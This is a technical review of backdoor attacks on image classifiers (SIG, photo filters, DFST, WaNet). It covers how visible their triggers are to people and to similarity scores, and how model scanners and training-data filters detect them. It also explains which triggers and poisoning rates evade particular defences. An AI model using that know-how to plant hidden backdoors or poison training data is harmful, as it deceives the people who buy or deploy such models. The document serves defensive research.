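Barni and colleagues call SIG's ramp "perceptually invisible" on handwritten digits, Nguyen and Tran call their warp imperceptible, and Cheng and colleagues call DFST stealthy. These claims differ. A trigger is invisible if a viewer cannot tell the altered image from the original, looks natural if the altered image raises no suspicion when seen alone, and preserves the class if the image still shows what it showed before. A photograph with the Nashville filter looks natural and preserves the class, but anyone who sees it beside the original will notice the yellow cast. A sticker on a stop sign preserves the class but is neither invisible nor natural-looking.

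Cheng and colleagues treat two of these claims as equivalent. They define an attack as stealthy if the altered images look like natural examples of their true class, then restate this as a perfect classifier giving them their original labels. The restatement is weaker, because a perfect classifier would still label the stop sign with the sticker correctly. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses "stealth" for a small loss of clean accuracy, which is unrelated to how the images look.

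Which kind of visibility matters depends on who inspects the images. A defender who has the originals can subtract them from the triggered images and detect even a slight warp. Someone checking images collected online has no originals, so SIG's poisoned images mainly need to look natural. The buyer of a WaNet or DFST model never sees the poisoned training images, so for these attacks visibility matters only if a person looks at the triggered images the attacker later submits to the model.

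### Tests with human viewers

For their user study, Nguyen and Tran altered 25 traffic-sign images from GTSRB with each of five attacks. For each attack, they mixed the altered images with the originals and asked 40 people which ones were genuine. The participants had first learned how the attack worked and what its traces looked like. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Trigger | Altered images | Clean images | All images |
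|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Blended picture | 1.4 | 10.1 | 5.7 |
| SIG | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Refool reflection | 2.3 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| WaNet | 38.6 | 17.4 | 28.0 |

WaNet was by far the hardest to spot, but Nguyen and Tran go too far in concluding that humans cannot detect it. They compare the 38.6% of warped images that passed as clean with the 50% expected from guessing, which ignores the answers on clean images. Participants flagged 61.4% of the warped images and only 17.4% of the clean ones. People who could not see the warp would have flagged both groups equally often.

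The images were also only 32 by 32 pixels. Edges at that size are already blurred and jagged, which helps to hide a quarter-pixel shift. But traffic signs have simple outlines that make a warp easier to notice. Of the warped images that participants caught most often, one showed a circular sign that was not quite round and another showed a sign with a slightly curved edge. The paper does not give the strength of the SIG wave, and the study did not include a photo filter or DFST.

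In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a larger study that did include the Nashville filter. They collected 1,526 questionnaires from computer science students, each with 20 images or pairs of images from six datasets. One version showed each altered image beside its original, another gave three clean images from the same dataset for reference, and a third gave no reference. The table shows the percentage of images that participants flagged. The paper gives a single range for the filter that covers both versions without originals.

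| Images | Beside the original | Three reference images | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nashville filter | 98.6 | 33–39 | 33–39 |
| WaNet | 28.5 | 17.8 | 32.6 |
| Clean | 5.2 | 12.5 | 23.7 |

The filter was obvious beside the original, but most participants accepted the filtered image when they saw it alone, flagging it only slightly more often than WaNet's warp. WaNet was hard to spot in all three versions. Without the originals, participants flagged it only 5 to 9 percentage points more often than clean images. That gap is approximate because false alarm rates varied between datasets, from under 5.5% on ImageNet to 48.8% on a set of digits with coloured backgrounds.

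Participants in the WaNet study caught about twice as many warped images as participants in *Hide and Seek* who saw no reference image. The two studies used different images, but the WaNet participants' training probably explains much of the gap, since people who know about the warp can check for bent edges. Someone who doesn't suspect an attack is more like the participants in *Hide and Seek*.

Even a visible trigger can go unnoticed in a large dataset. Participants given three reference images took a median of 66 seconds to judge 20 images. At that speed, checking CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 46 hours.

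### Whether unattacked models recognise the altered images

Cheng and colleagues gave images altered by DFST to models without a backdoor, not to people, and measured how often the models still predicted the true class. The table gives this accuracy in percent, with a range where they tested several networks.

| Images | Clean | DFST | Instagram filter | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91–93 | 55–61 | 30–35 | 41–51 |
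| GTSRB | 96–97 | 58–88 | 16–42 | 43–47 |
| Faces | 82–83 | 74–81 | 56–64 | 55–57 |
| ImageNet subset | 91 | 65 | 68 | 67 |

DFST's best result was on GTSRB with a VGG network, which recognised 88% of the DFST images and 35% of the filtered ones. But on ImageNet, the filter scored three points higher than DFST, a difference of only six images out of 200.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models can still largely recognise DFST images. That is generous for CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by more than 30 points. They attribute the losses to the models never having seen the sunset style in training. This explanation is reasonable, but it could also apply to the filter, since a network trained on colour photographs may fail to recognise a stop sign in a black-and-white photograph that a person would recognise.

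The test therefore roughly checks whether the trigger preserves the class, but it is a poor measure of whether the image looks natural. A small sticker would probably do well on it despite being easy to see. Cheng and colleagues support their claim that DFST looks more natural than earlier triggers only with example pictures.

### What PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS measure

Most papers use similarity scores instead of viewers. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

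PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the average squared difference between the pixel values of the two images. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller difference. Doubling every pixel's change lowers PSNR by 6 dB.

For SIG, the score depends almost entirely on the strength Δ. The average square of a sine wave is one half, so the MSE is Δ²/2, apart from clipping. This gives 31.1 dB at strength 10, 25.1 dB at 20, 19.1 dB at 40 and 15.6 dB at 60. *IU* (2026), a paper on another backdoor attack, describes triggers at about 19 dB as visibly intrusive and its own at 28 dB as minimally visible. Barni and colleagues describe their wave of strength 20 as almost, though not perfectly, invisible, which fits this scale. A wave of strength 40, which is common in later papers, should be easy to see.

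PSNR ignores how the change is arranged. The structural similarity index, SSIM, takes some account of this. *3S-Attack* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in simpler notation is

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + a)(2c + b)] / [(μ² + μ′² + a)(σ² + σ′² + b)]

Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the original and altered images, σ² and σ′² are their variances, and c is their covariance. The small constants a and b prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Software usually computes the score in small windows and averages the results.

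On a plain grey area with a brightness of 100, brightening evenly by 14 levels and adding SIG stripes of strength 20 both give a PSNR of about 25 dB. With the usual constants, SSIM is 0.99 for the brightened area and 0.23 for the striped one, because the stripes add variation that the original lacks. Texture hides stripes, and SSIM reflects this. If the area already has a busy texture, with a standard deviation of 45 levels, the same stripes give an SSIM of about 0.95.

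LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the internal features that a pretrained network computes for the two images. Identical images score 0, and higher values mean a larger difference.

Scores that add up pixel changes are especially misleading for warps and colour shifts. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by a quarter of a pixel changes the pixels along it by about 64 levels, although the edge looks the same. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Tajalli and colleagues measured a total pixel change of 46.5 for WaNet and 13.2 for a patch, but participants in the WaNet study missed far more warps than patches. These scores also overstate how visible colour filters are, because filters change nearly every pixel.

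*Hide and Seek* also tested how well the scores predict what people notice. Across all the attacks, the rank correlation between PSNR and the share of images participants flagged was −0.82 when they saw the originals and −0.48 when they had no reference. For LPIPS, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.59. The scores are therefore a fair guide to whether a trigger is invisible, but a weaker guide to whether it looks natural. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) also found that changes people cannot see can distort the scores from learned measures such as LPIPS, even though these measures usually agree with human judgement.

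### Measured similarity of the four attacks

Three comparisons cover different combinations of the attacks, all including WaNet. *DEFEAT* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers SIG, DFST and WaNet. *Hide and Seek* covers SIG's ramp, the Nashville filter and WaNet. The most recent, by Tajalli and colleagues, includes only DFST and WaNet. Each cell gives PSNR in dB, SSIM and LPIPS, in that order.

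| Study | Images | SIG | Filter | DFST | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Six datasets, averaged | 25.6 / 0.87 / 0.021 (ramp) | 12.6 / 0.72 / 0.083 | – | 33.6 / 0.98 / 0.003 |
| Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 25.2 / 0.96 / 0.002 | – | 16.8 / 0.72 / 0.088 | 19.3 / 0.89 / 0.009 |
| Zhao and colleagues | GTSRB | 25.3 / 0.71 / 0.085 | – | 21.6 / 0.76 / 0.251 | 30.1 / 0.97 / 0.058 |
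| Zhao and colleagues | ImageNet | 25.3 / 0.87 / 0.057 | – | 23.0 / 0.71 / 0.211 | 29.6 / 0.94 / 0.036 |
| Tajalli and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | – | – | 14.0 / 0.72 / 0.165 | 31.5 / 0.98 / 0.004 |
| Tajalli and colleagues | Imagenette | – | – | 13.5 / 0.69 / 0.335 | 33.3 / 0.98 / 0.014 |

WaNet changes the image least in every row except Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 row, where SIG changes it less. That row gives WaNet a PSNR of 19.3 dB, compared with 31.5 dB in the newer study. WaNet's squared error was therefore about 16 times larger in the Zhao study. The two groups probably used different warps, so this row deserves little weight.

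SIG's PSNR in *DEFEAT* is almost the same on all three datasets and close to the 25.1 dB calculated above, which suggests that Zhao and colleagues used a strength of 20. Its SSIM, however, ranges from 0.71 to 0.96, so the same wave can be much easier to see on some images than on others. These figures also apply to only one strength, and a wave strengthened to 60 at test time would be easy to see.

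DFST and the filter have the lowest PSNR, so both should be easy to notice beside the original. Most viewers still accepted the filtered images when they saw them alone, even though the filter's PSNR was only 12.6 dB, so DFST's low scores do not show that it looks unnatural. Only a test with viewers could show whether it does, and neither user study included DFST.

### Why some changes stand out

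SIG's stripes form a regular pattern unrelated to anything in the scene. They are easiest to see on plain surfaces, such as the face of a traffic sign, which helps explain why participants in the WaNet study missed so few of them. SIG's ramp is harder to see because it changes by only about one brightness level per column and has no visible edges.

A photo filter changes colours consistently across the picture, so no single part looks out of place. Viewers rarely know what the light was like or whether someone edited the photograph, and they accept a wide range of colours as normal. The filter would look more suspicious in images from a fixed camera that always produces similar colours.

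DFST has a similar advantage because its style imitates lighting. An orange glow is plausible in a street scene, but probably less so in an indoor photograph or a studio portrait. The trigger therefore looks more natural when the style suits the pictures, and the attacker can choose the style.

WaNet's warp adds no new content and leaves the colours almost unchanged. Viewers can detect it mainly where they know what shape to expect, such as a circle or a straight edge. *Hide and Seek* also found that the warp was harder to notice in larger images, where a half-pixel shift is a smaller part of the picture. That result applies to the smooth warp, not to the pixel-by-pixel jitter that some researchers use on large images.

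## Scanning a model for a whole-image trigger

The buyer of a finished model has no triggered images and can only examine the model. In *BEAGLE*, Cheng and colleagues tested how accurate existing scanners are in this situation. For each kind of trigger, they mixed 20 backdoored models with 20 clean ones and recorded the share that each scanner classified correctly, where guessing would score 0.50.

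| Scanner | Patch, works on all classes | Patch, works on one class | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| ABS, patch version | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| ABS, filter version | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| BEAGLE | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Each of the older scanners did well only on the kind of trigger its search could represent. Switching ABS to its filter version improved its results on Nashville but worsened them on patches. Each test used 40 models, so one model changes the score by 0.025, and even the 0.65 on WaNet is hard to tell from guessing.

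On one WaNet model, Neural Cleanse found a change that produced the target label, but it was so large that it resembled ordinary features of the target class, so the scanner did not flag the model. The best filter that ABS found for the same model worked on only 20% of images. Cheng and colleagues explain that the images that activate a backdoor can occupy a small, isolated region. A search that starts from clean images and follows the gradient of the loss tends to end up in the much larger region of genuine target-class images.

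### BEAGLE: a scanner built from captured images

BEAGLE provides better guidance on what to search for, but only after someone has caught an attack. Cheng and colleagues assume that users have noticed odd misclassifications and saved the images that caused them. For each captured model, an analyst supplies ten triggered images, 100 unrelated clean images, the labels involved and a pretrained generator of realistic images.

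The first step splits each captured image into a clean picture and a trigger, neither of which the analyst has seen separately. The method makes a rough guess at the trigger and removes it from the captured image. The generator turns what is left into a realistic picture, and comparing that picture with the captured image improves the guess. The optimisation repeats this cycle under several conditions. The model must give the recovered clean picture its true label, and the recovered trigger must produce the target label on that picture and on the 100 other clean images. Combining the recovered picture and trigger must also reproduce the captured image.

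To remove a trigger, the method needs a formula for how the attacker added it. BEAGLE tries two. The patching form is the blending formula from Neural Cleanse. BEAGLE sorts SIG into this group, with a mask that has about the same value everywhere, because adding a faint wave is much like blending in a faint picture. The transforming form computes each new pixel from a 3 by 3 block of old ones:

x′(i, j) = Σ w(i, j, p, q) · x(i + p, j + q) + b(i, j)

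The sum runs over p and q from −1 to 1, separately for each colour channel. Every pixel has its own nine weights w and constant b, which stay the same for all images. For the Nashville filter, only the central weight is nonzero, and all pixels share the same values. The Toaster filter darkens the edges of the image, so its values must vary with position.

A WaNet warp also fits the formula exactly if no shift exceeds one pixel, and at most four of the nine weights are then above zero. Gotham does not fit exactly, because the formula never mixes the colour channels and so cannot turn a colour picture grey. The recovered Gotham triggers were therefore approximations, but they still succeeded on 100% of images.

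On a 32 by 32 colour image, the formula has 30,720 coefficients, compared with 36 in the ABS rule, and a search over that many can also find changes that fool a clean model. BEAGLE therefore restricts the search to changes that resemble the captured attacks. It groups the recovered triggers into clusters and describes each coefficient in a cluster by its mean μ and standard deviation σ. The new scanner then adds a penalty proportional to |f − μ| whenever a coefficient f falls outside μ ± 1.04σ, a range that covers the middle 70% of a normal distribution.

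Cheng and colleagues added these penalties to ABS and tested it on SIG, WaNet and DFST. For WaNet and DFST, they included the extra training steps from the original attacks. Each test used 30 backdoored and 30 clean models, or 20 of each on ImageNet. The captured images came from five other models per attack.

| Attack | Images | Accuracy, ABS alone | Accuracy, ABS with BEAGLE | Backdoored models missed, before and after |
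|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 29, 5 |
| SIG | GTSRB | 0.50 | 0.97 | 30, 2 |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 25, 3 |
| WaNet | ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.90 | 16, 3 |
| DFST | CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 24, 5 |

The DFST result matters most, because detoxification was designed to defeat the kind of search that ABS runs. Given some information about what the style looks like, a scanner much like ABS found 25 of the 30 backdoors with no false alarms.

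The margin between backdoored and clean models was narrow, though. The scanner flags a model if the recovered trigger works on at least 88% of test images. In the DFST search, recovered triggers worked on an average of 96% of images for backdoored models and 79% for clean ones. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, the averages were 94% and 80%. A slightly lower threshold could therefore have produced many false alarms, and some clean models may contain natural backdoors that would cause false alarms at any threshold.

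The more serious limitation is that the captured attack must be of the same type as the one being scanned for. When Cheng and colleagues ran scanners built from other attacks on 20 WaNet models, the scanner built from patch attacks missed all 20 and the one built from filter attacks missed 18. The 0.95 in the first table therefore applies to a defender who has already caught WaNet in other models, and BEAGLE offers little help to the first victims of a new attack.

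A shortcut, applying the recovered triggers directly to the models under test, scored 0.83 on Nashville and 0.80 on Toaster but only 0.58 on WaNet. The difference makes sense because a Nashville filter is the same in every model, while each WaNet attacker draws a new random warp. One captured example of a filter trigger can therefore be useful even without a new scanner.

### FeatureRE: looking for the trigger inside the network

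A defender with no captured images has to find the trigger from clean images alone. FeatureRE, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looks for a property that any trigger working on all images should have. Because such a trigger produces the target label whatever else the picture shows, a particular set of activations inside the network should be enough to determine the label, regardless of the other activations.

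The method splits the network at its last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image x into features a = A(x), and the second part, B, turns the features into a label. The search then resembles Neural Cleanse but replaces features instead of pixels:

ℓ(y*, B((1 − m) · a + m · t))

Here m selects the features to replace, t holds their new values and y* is the suspected target label. Fixing only some of the features defines a flat region of the feature space, which Wang and colleagues call a hyperplane.

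Pixels have a limited range, but features do not, so this search alone could settle on values that no image produces. ABS had the same problem with neurons that changed the label only at impossible activations. FeatureRE solves it by training an image-altering network F at the same time and setting t to the average features of the altered images. Three limits apply:

- The altered image F(x) must stay close to x, measured by the mean squared pixel difference.
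- The selected features must have nearly the same values for all the altered images, so that they lie close to one hyperplane.
- The mask m must select only a small share of the features.

The method runs this search for every pair of source and target classes and flags the model if the replaced features produce the target label more than 80% of the time.

To check the underlying idea, Wang and colleagues trained six CIFAR-10 networks with backdoors, including SIG, filter and WaNet backdoors. They picked out the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each backdoor. These neurons had similar activations on most triggered images, but not on clean ones. FeatureRE's detection accuracy averaged 93% across four datasets and a set of attacks including these three.

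### UNICORN: searching for the right representation

A year later, Wang and colleagues kept this idea about features in *UNICORN* but changed how the search builds the trigger. Their general formula for a triggered image contains a transformation φ from pixels into another representation, which the defender does not know. The scanner therefore trains two U-Nets, P to stand in for φ and Q for its inverse, and searches for them together with the mask and the pattern:

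x′ = Q((1 − m) · P(x) + m · t)

The search minimises the classification loss ℓ(y*, f(x′)) under four constraints:

- Invertibility: Q(P(x)) must be almost identical to x. Otherwise Q could repaint every picture as the target class without any trigger.
- Mask size: m may cover about 10% of the transformed space. This is the small-trigger assumption of Neural Cleanse, applied to the new representation instead of the pixels.
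- Similarity: the SSIM between x and x′ must exceed 0.85.
- Disentanglement: the features that carry the trigger must produce the target label even when the remaining features come from a different image.

The last constraint works much like feature replacement in FeatureRE. Suppose the altered image shows a dog. The scanner takes up to 10% of the image's features, combines them with the remaining features from a picture of a ship, and checks whether the rest of the network still returns the target label. An ordinary change that only makes the dog look a little more like the target class should fail this test.

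Disentanglement raised the average success rate of the recovered triggers on EfficientNet-B0 from 64.56% to 94.25%. Wang and colleagues measured these rates on images that the search had not used, so the constraint seems to guide the search towards triggers that work on new images.

UNICORN was tested on eight CIFAR-10 networks and three ImageNet ones, with ten clean images per class. The triggers it recovered had an average success rate of 95.60% across all eight attacks in the paper. The table gives the results, in percent, for SIG, three Instagram filters and WaNet. The last two columns compare UNICORN with Neural Cleanse on a single CIFAR-10 ResNet18.

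| Trigger | UNICORN, average of 11 networks | Lowest and highest | ResNet18, UNICORN | ResNet18, Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 95.7 | 85.5, 99.6 | 99.17 | 89.69 |
| 1977 filter | 96.3 | 92.4, 99.0 | 96.54 | 63.63 |
| Kelvin filter | 97.0 | 93.6, 99.6 | 94.57 | 67.46 |
| Moon filter | 96.3 | 91.4, 99.3 | 97.50 | 73.93 |
| WaNet | 95.6 | 84.5, 100 | 99.95 | 61.90 |

Neural Cleanse did much better on SIG than on the filters or WaNet, which is consistent with classifying SIG as a pixel-space trigger. However, a search may also find an effective change in a clean model, so a high success rate alone does not show that a model has a backdoor.

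Wang and colleagues tested detection on 20 backdoored and 20 clean ResNet18 models per attack. UNICORN correctly classified 97.5% of the models for the 1977 filter and 92.5% for WaNet, compared with 52.5% and 67.5% for Neural Cleanse. They did not run this test on SIG.

ResNet18 was a favourable choice for testing UNICORN against WaNet. UNICORN flags a model when a recovered trigger succeeds on more than 90% of images. On two of the eleven networks, the recovered WaNet triggers succeeded on only 84.45% and 85.93% of images, so this rule would have missed both backdoors.

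The Nashville filter and DFST typically have an SSIM of around 0.7, so if UNICORN requires more than 0.85, it cannot return triggers that strong and has to find a milder change that also activates the backdoor. Its results on the other three filters suggest that such substitutes often exist for filters. Those results are weak evidence about DFST, because DFST's detoxification is meant to remove simple substitutes, and Wang and colleagues did not test UNICORN on it.

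FeatureRE's limit on squared pixel differences has the same problem to a greater degree. In *Hide and Seek*, the filter's squared error was over a hundred times WaNet's, so a limit tight enough to be useful against a warp would exclude the full filter.

### DISTIL and the retests

Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, in *DISTIL*, a 2025 conference paper, address a different weakness. Pixel-by-pixel searches often return noise that fools clean and backdoored models alike. DISTIL instead uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each of 50 steps, the scanner nudges the picture in the direction that raises

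log [f(target | x) / f(source | x)]

where f is the model under test, and it adds fresh random noise to discourage fragile solutions. Because the generator has learned from real pictures, it tends to produce patterns with some visual structure.

The scanner then adds the finished pattern to held-out images of the source class. Each pair's score is the average probability of the target class minus that of the source class, and the model's score is the highest over all pairs. Checking every pair takes 90 searches for ten classes but 39,800 for 200 classes. A faster version tries only the source class least similar to each target, so it needs only one search per class.

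DISTIL searches for a pattern without using data but needs data for scoring, although Mirzaei and colleagues call the whole method data-free. Its accuracy was 79.5% on the second TrojAI round, where half of the backdoored models use filters. Accuracy fell to 65.2% when they replaced the diffusion model with a direct search over pixels.

They also compared DISTIL with eleven other scanners on models from BackdoorBench. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of the twelve. BTI-DBF, another inversion method, separates ordinary features from those of the trigger.

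| Attack | Images | Neural Cleanse | ABS | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | CIFAR-10 | 52.0 | 56.5 | 65.6 | 81.9 | 92.8 |
| SIG | GTSRB | 52.0 | 56.3 | 65.7 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| SIG | TinyImageNet | 54.8 | 58.7 | 63.2 | 77.1 | 89.3 |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 63.7 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| WaNet | GTSRB | 63.3 | 57.4 | 65.4 | 88.2 | 86.0 |
| WaNet | TinyImageNet | 46.4 | 56.0 | 61.8 | 80.6 | 81.6 |

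DISTIL led clearly on SIG. On WaNet it was roughly level with BTI-DBF, which beat it on two of the three datasets. These results are plausible because DISTIL adds its trigger to the image, and an added pattern can reproduce a SIG wave but not a warp. On WaNet models, DISTIL must therefore be finding some other pattern that activates the backdoor.

UNICORN's accuracy on WaNet was 65.3% in the test by Mirzaei and colleagues and 92.5% in its own paper. Part of the gap may come from the networks tested, since Mirzaei and colleagues included vision transformers and other designs, while the original detection test used only ResNet18.

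Seven of the eleven rival scanners have accuracies on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB that are within half a point of each other, for both SIG and WaNet. Accuracies would rarely be this close on separate sets of models trained on different kinds of images. DISTIL's lead over these seven is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

A scanner may correctly flag a model as backdoored but identify the wrong target label. On GTSRB, DISTIL's best trigger indicated the attacker's label in 70% of SIG models and 75% of WaNet models. For UNICORN, the figures were 35% and 45%.

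FeatureRE did poorly in a separate retest by Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models with many network designs. It found 43.67% of the backdoors overall but only 26.67% on CIFAR-10, and it wrongly flagged 12.86% of the clean models. The detection rates combine all the attacks tested, which included WaNet but not SIG, filter or DFST.

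The paper lists almost the same overall detection rate for Neural Cleanse, 45.33%, but its results for the four datasets work out to 58.3%. Neural Cleanse therefore found more of these backdoors than the method meant to replace it, helped by the patch triggers in the set. To save time on the two datasets with the most classes, Yu and colleagues had both scanners examine only the suspected target class, an advantage a real defender would not have.

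### Reading the backdoor from the final layer

Yu and colleagues' own scanner, DFBScanner, doesn't search for a trigger at all. It reads the weights of the network's last layer, which computes a score w · f + b for each class from the image's features f. If the trigger changes the features by δ, the model chooses the target class t over another class j when

(w_t − w_j) · f + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) > 0

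The first term is the ordinary comparison between the two classes, and it usually favours the true class. Training therefore has to make the other two terms large enough to outweigh it, which it can do by aligning the target's weights with δ or by raising the target's constant b_t. Either change may leave the target class with unusual numbers in the last layer, whether the trigger is a patch or a warp.

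Different attacks and networks make different statistics look unusual. An earlier scanner that checked only each class's average weight found 64.08% of the backdoors in the same test. DFBScanner uses up to 62 statistics, such as the spread of a class's weights and how much their direction differs from that of other classes' weights. It combines these into one score per class and compares the model's profile of scores with the average profile of clean models.

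The most accurate version found 97.17% of the backdoors, wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models, and took about a millisecond per model. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the detection rate was almost the same, but the false alarm rate rose to 4.19%. CIFAR-10 was the hardest of the four datasets, with a detection rate of 90.16% and a false alarm rate of 7.14%.

These results depend on many reference models. Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the statistics and thresholds, and the most accurate version uses separate settings for each combination of network and dataset. Someone checking a single unusual model would have to train a comparable collection first.

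### A backdoor direction in vision transformers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček et al., 2026) examines what a backdoor looks like inside a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square pieces and keeps a vector of activations for each piece, plus one summary vector that it uses to produce its answer. Each layer adds to these vectors. The study included WaNet but not SIG, filters or DFST.

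For each layer, they ran clean images and their triggered versions through the model and averaged the difference in activations:

r = average of (triggered activations − clean activations)

Adding this direction to the activations of clean images produced the target label for 93.7% of them on average, as expected if the direction carries the backdoor. Subtracting it from the activations of triggered images restored the correct label for 53.8%.

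They then edited the weights so that no layer could write anything along the direction. With r scaled to length 1, each matrix W that contributes to the vectors becomes

W − r rᵀ W

The product rᵀW gives the component of the matrix's output along r, and the formula subtracts that component. Across 33 models, this cut the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. For a WaNet model trained on TinyImageNet with 10% poisoning, the ASR dropped from 99.5% to 0.7%. The warp then had almost no effect, as the model classified 60.4% of the warped images correctly, compared with 61.6% of clean images.

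Calculating r requires the attacker's trigger, so Karayalçin and colleagues present this as an analysis of how backdoors work, not a defence. A defender would first have to recover the trigger by some other method.

They also propose a detection method that needs neither the trigger nor any images. It is based on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut, so early layers may already contribute to the target class's score. For each class, the scanner takes the vector that the final layer uses to compute that class's score and multiplies it by the weight matrices of the first few layers. It counts how many of the resulting values exceed a threshold in magnitude, and flags the model if one class has far more than the rest.

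This easily detected WaNet but did not work at all on a patch attack, the reverse of the usual result. The reason is probably how the model recognises the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that each piece of the picture is distorted enough to reveal a warp by itself, so early layers can pass the information on at once. A fixed pattern looks different in each piece and takes more layers to recognise.

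The paper reports detection scores over a grid of thresholds and layer counts. WaNet stood out at many of these settings, but a defender would still have to choose one, and the main text gives no false alarm rate for clean models. The paper also acknowledges that an attacker who controls the training could avoid leaving this signature.

Another of their experiments may help explain why scanners that cannot represent a warp sometimes detect WaNet anyway. They made small adversarial changes to 3,200 clean images for a CIFAR-100 WaNet model, without aiming at any particular label. The model gave 128 of them the backdoor's target label. In the middle layers, the activation changes for these 128 images pointed in nearly the same direction as the real trigger's, with a median cosine similarity of 0.87. For the other images, the median was −0.17. Small pixel changes can thus activate the backdoor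 without reproducing the warp. The same comparison for *BadNets* patches showed no such match.

### What each scanner needs

The methods require quite different things from the defender, which can matter as much as their accuracy.

| Scanner | Images | Other requirements | Tested separately on |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAGLE | 10 triggered and 100 clean per captured model | Captured models with the same type of attack, an image generator | SIG, filter, DFST, WaNet |
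| FeatureRE | A few clean ones per class | None | SIG, filter, WaNet |
| UNICORN | 10 clean per class | None | SIG, filter, WaNet |
| DISTIL | Clean ones for scoring | A pretrained diffusion model | SIG, WaNet |
| DFBScanner | None | Hundreds of clean and backdoored reference models | None of the four |
| Weight check by Karayalçin and colleagues | None | A vision transformer, suitable thresholds | WaNet |

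A company that buys one model and has some test images can run FeatureRE, UNICORN or DISTIL. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 network, which is acceptable for a single model with ten classes. Running time becomes a problem with more classes. Yu and colleagues found that FeatureRE needed about six minutes per model on CIFAR-10, but they estimated that it would need 14 hours for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet.

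DFBScanner suits a website that hosts thousands of models, many of which share the same few network designs. The site could train the reference models once and then check each upload in milliseconds. BEAGLE suits an organisation that investigates attacks and can share the resulting scanners with others, who need only clean images to use them.

There is less evidence on detecting DFST than on detecting the other attacks. Of these scanners, only BEAGLE has a published result for DFST, and that test used a single dataset and relied on captured DFST images. A buyer who has only clean images therefore has no scanner here that has been shown to find DFST.

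## Finding poisoned training images and triggered inputs

A defender who trains on outside data can delete the poisoned images and train again, while one who runs a finished model can only check inputs as they arrive. Filtering training data can tolerate more false positives, because losing 5% of the clean images usually reduces accuracy only slightly. An input check with the same false positive rate would reject 5% of clean images for as long as the model is in use. Abbasi and colleagues add that input checks slow the model down.

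Filtering the training data suits SIG, which arrives through poisoned data. A filter attack can arrive through poisoned data or in a finished model. Buyers of finished WaNet or DFST models can only check inputs. But WaNet also works when the attacker supplies only poisoned data, and the filtering tests below use it that way. A DFST attacker could in principle do something similar by running detoxification on a private model and supplying the resulting images.

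### Activation clustering and the size of the poisoned group

Activation clustering is one of the oldest ways to filter a training set. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, collects the internal features of all images with a given label, and splits them into two groups with the K-means clustering algorithm. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2024) explain the reasoning in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*. The features of a clean class form one compact cluster, which K-means tends to split into two groups of similar size, while those of a poisoned class should split into a large clean group and a small poisoned one. The method therefore flags a class whose groups differ enough in size and deletes the smaller group.

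This rule fails when a class has about as many poisoned images as clean ones. Suppose a class has 1,000 images and the attacker has altered 450 of them. Even if K-means separates them perfectly, groups of 450 and 550 look like the two halves of a clean class, so the defender deletes nothing. If the attacker has altered 550, the smaller group is the clean one. Very small poisoned groups are also a problem, because K-means is bad at separating groups of very unequal size.

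SIG images are often hard to detect by separating a class into clean and poisoned groups, because researchers have altered half of the target class or more. In BackdoorBench's 10% setting, every image in the target class is altered, so there is no clean group to find.

The preprint of the Siena paper, *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023), gives results for different shares of poisoned images in the target class. The results cover SIG's ramp on handwritten digits and its sine wave on traffic signs, both with false labels. An AUC of 1 means that a method separates poisoned from clean images perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than guessing.

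| Poisoned share of the class | Ramp: poisoned images found | Ramp: AUC | Sine wave: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.0% | 0.593 | 0.793 |
| 10% | 40.0% | 0.786 | 0.850 |
| 19% | 99.2% | 0.995 | 0.958 |
| 36% | 0% | 0.999 | 0.946 |
| 55% | 0% | 0.002 | 0.869 |

At 36% poisoning, the AUC for the ramp shows that the clusters were almost perfectly separate, but the size rule did not flag them because they were too similar in size. At 55%, a looser rule would have deleted the clean images and kept the poisoned ones. The sine wave caused a much milder decline, which the paper does not explain. Perhaps K-means did not split those classes neatly into poisoned and clean images.

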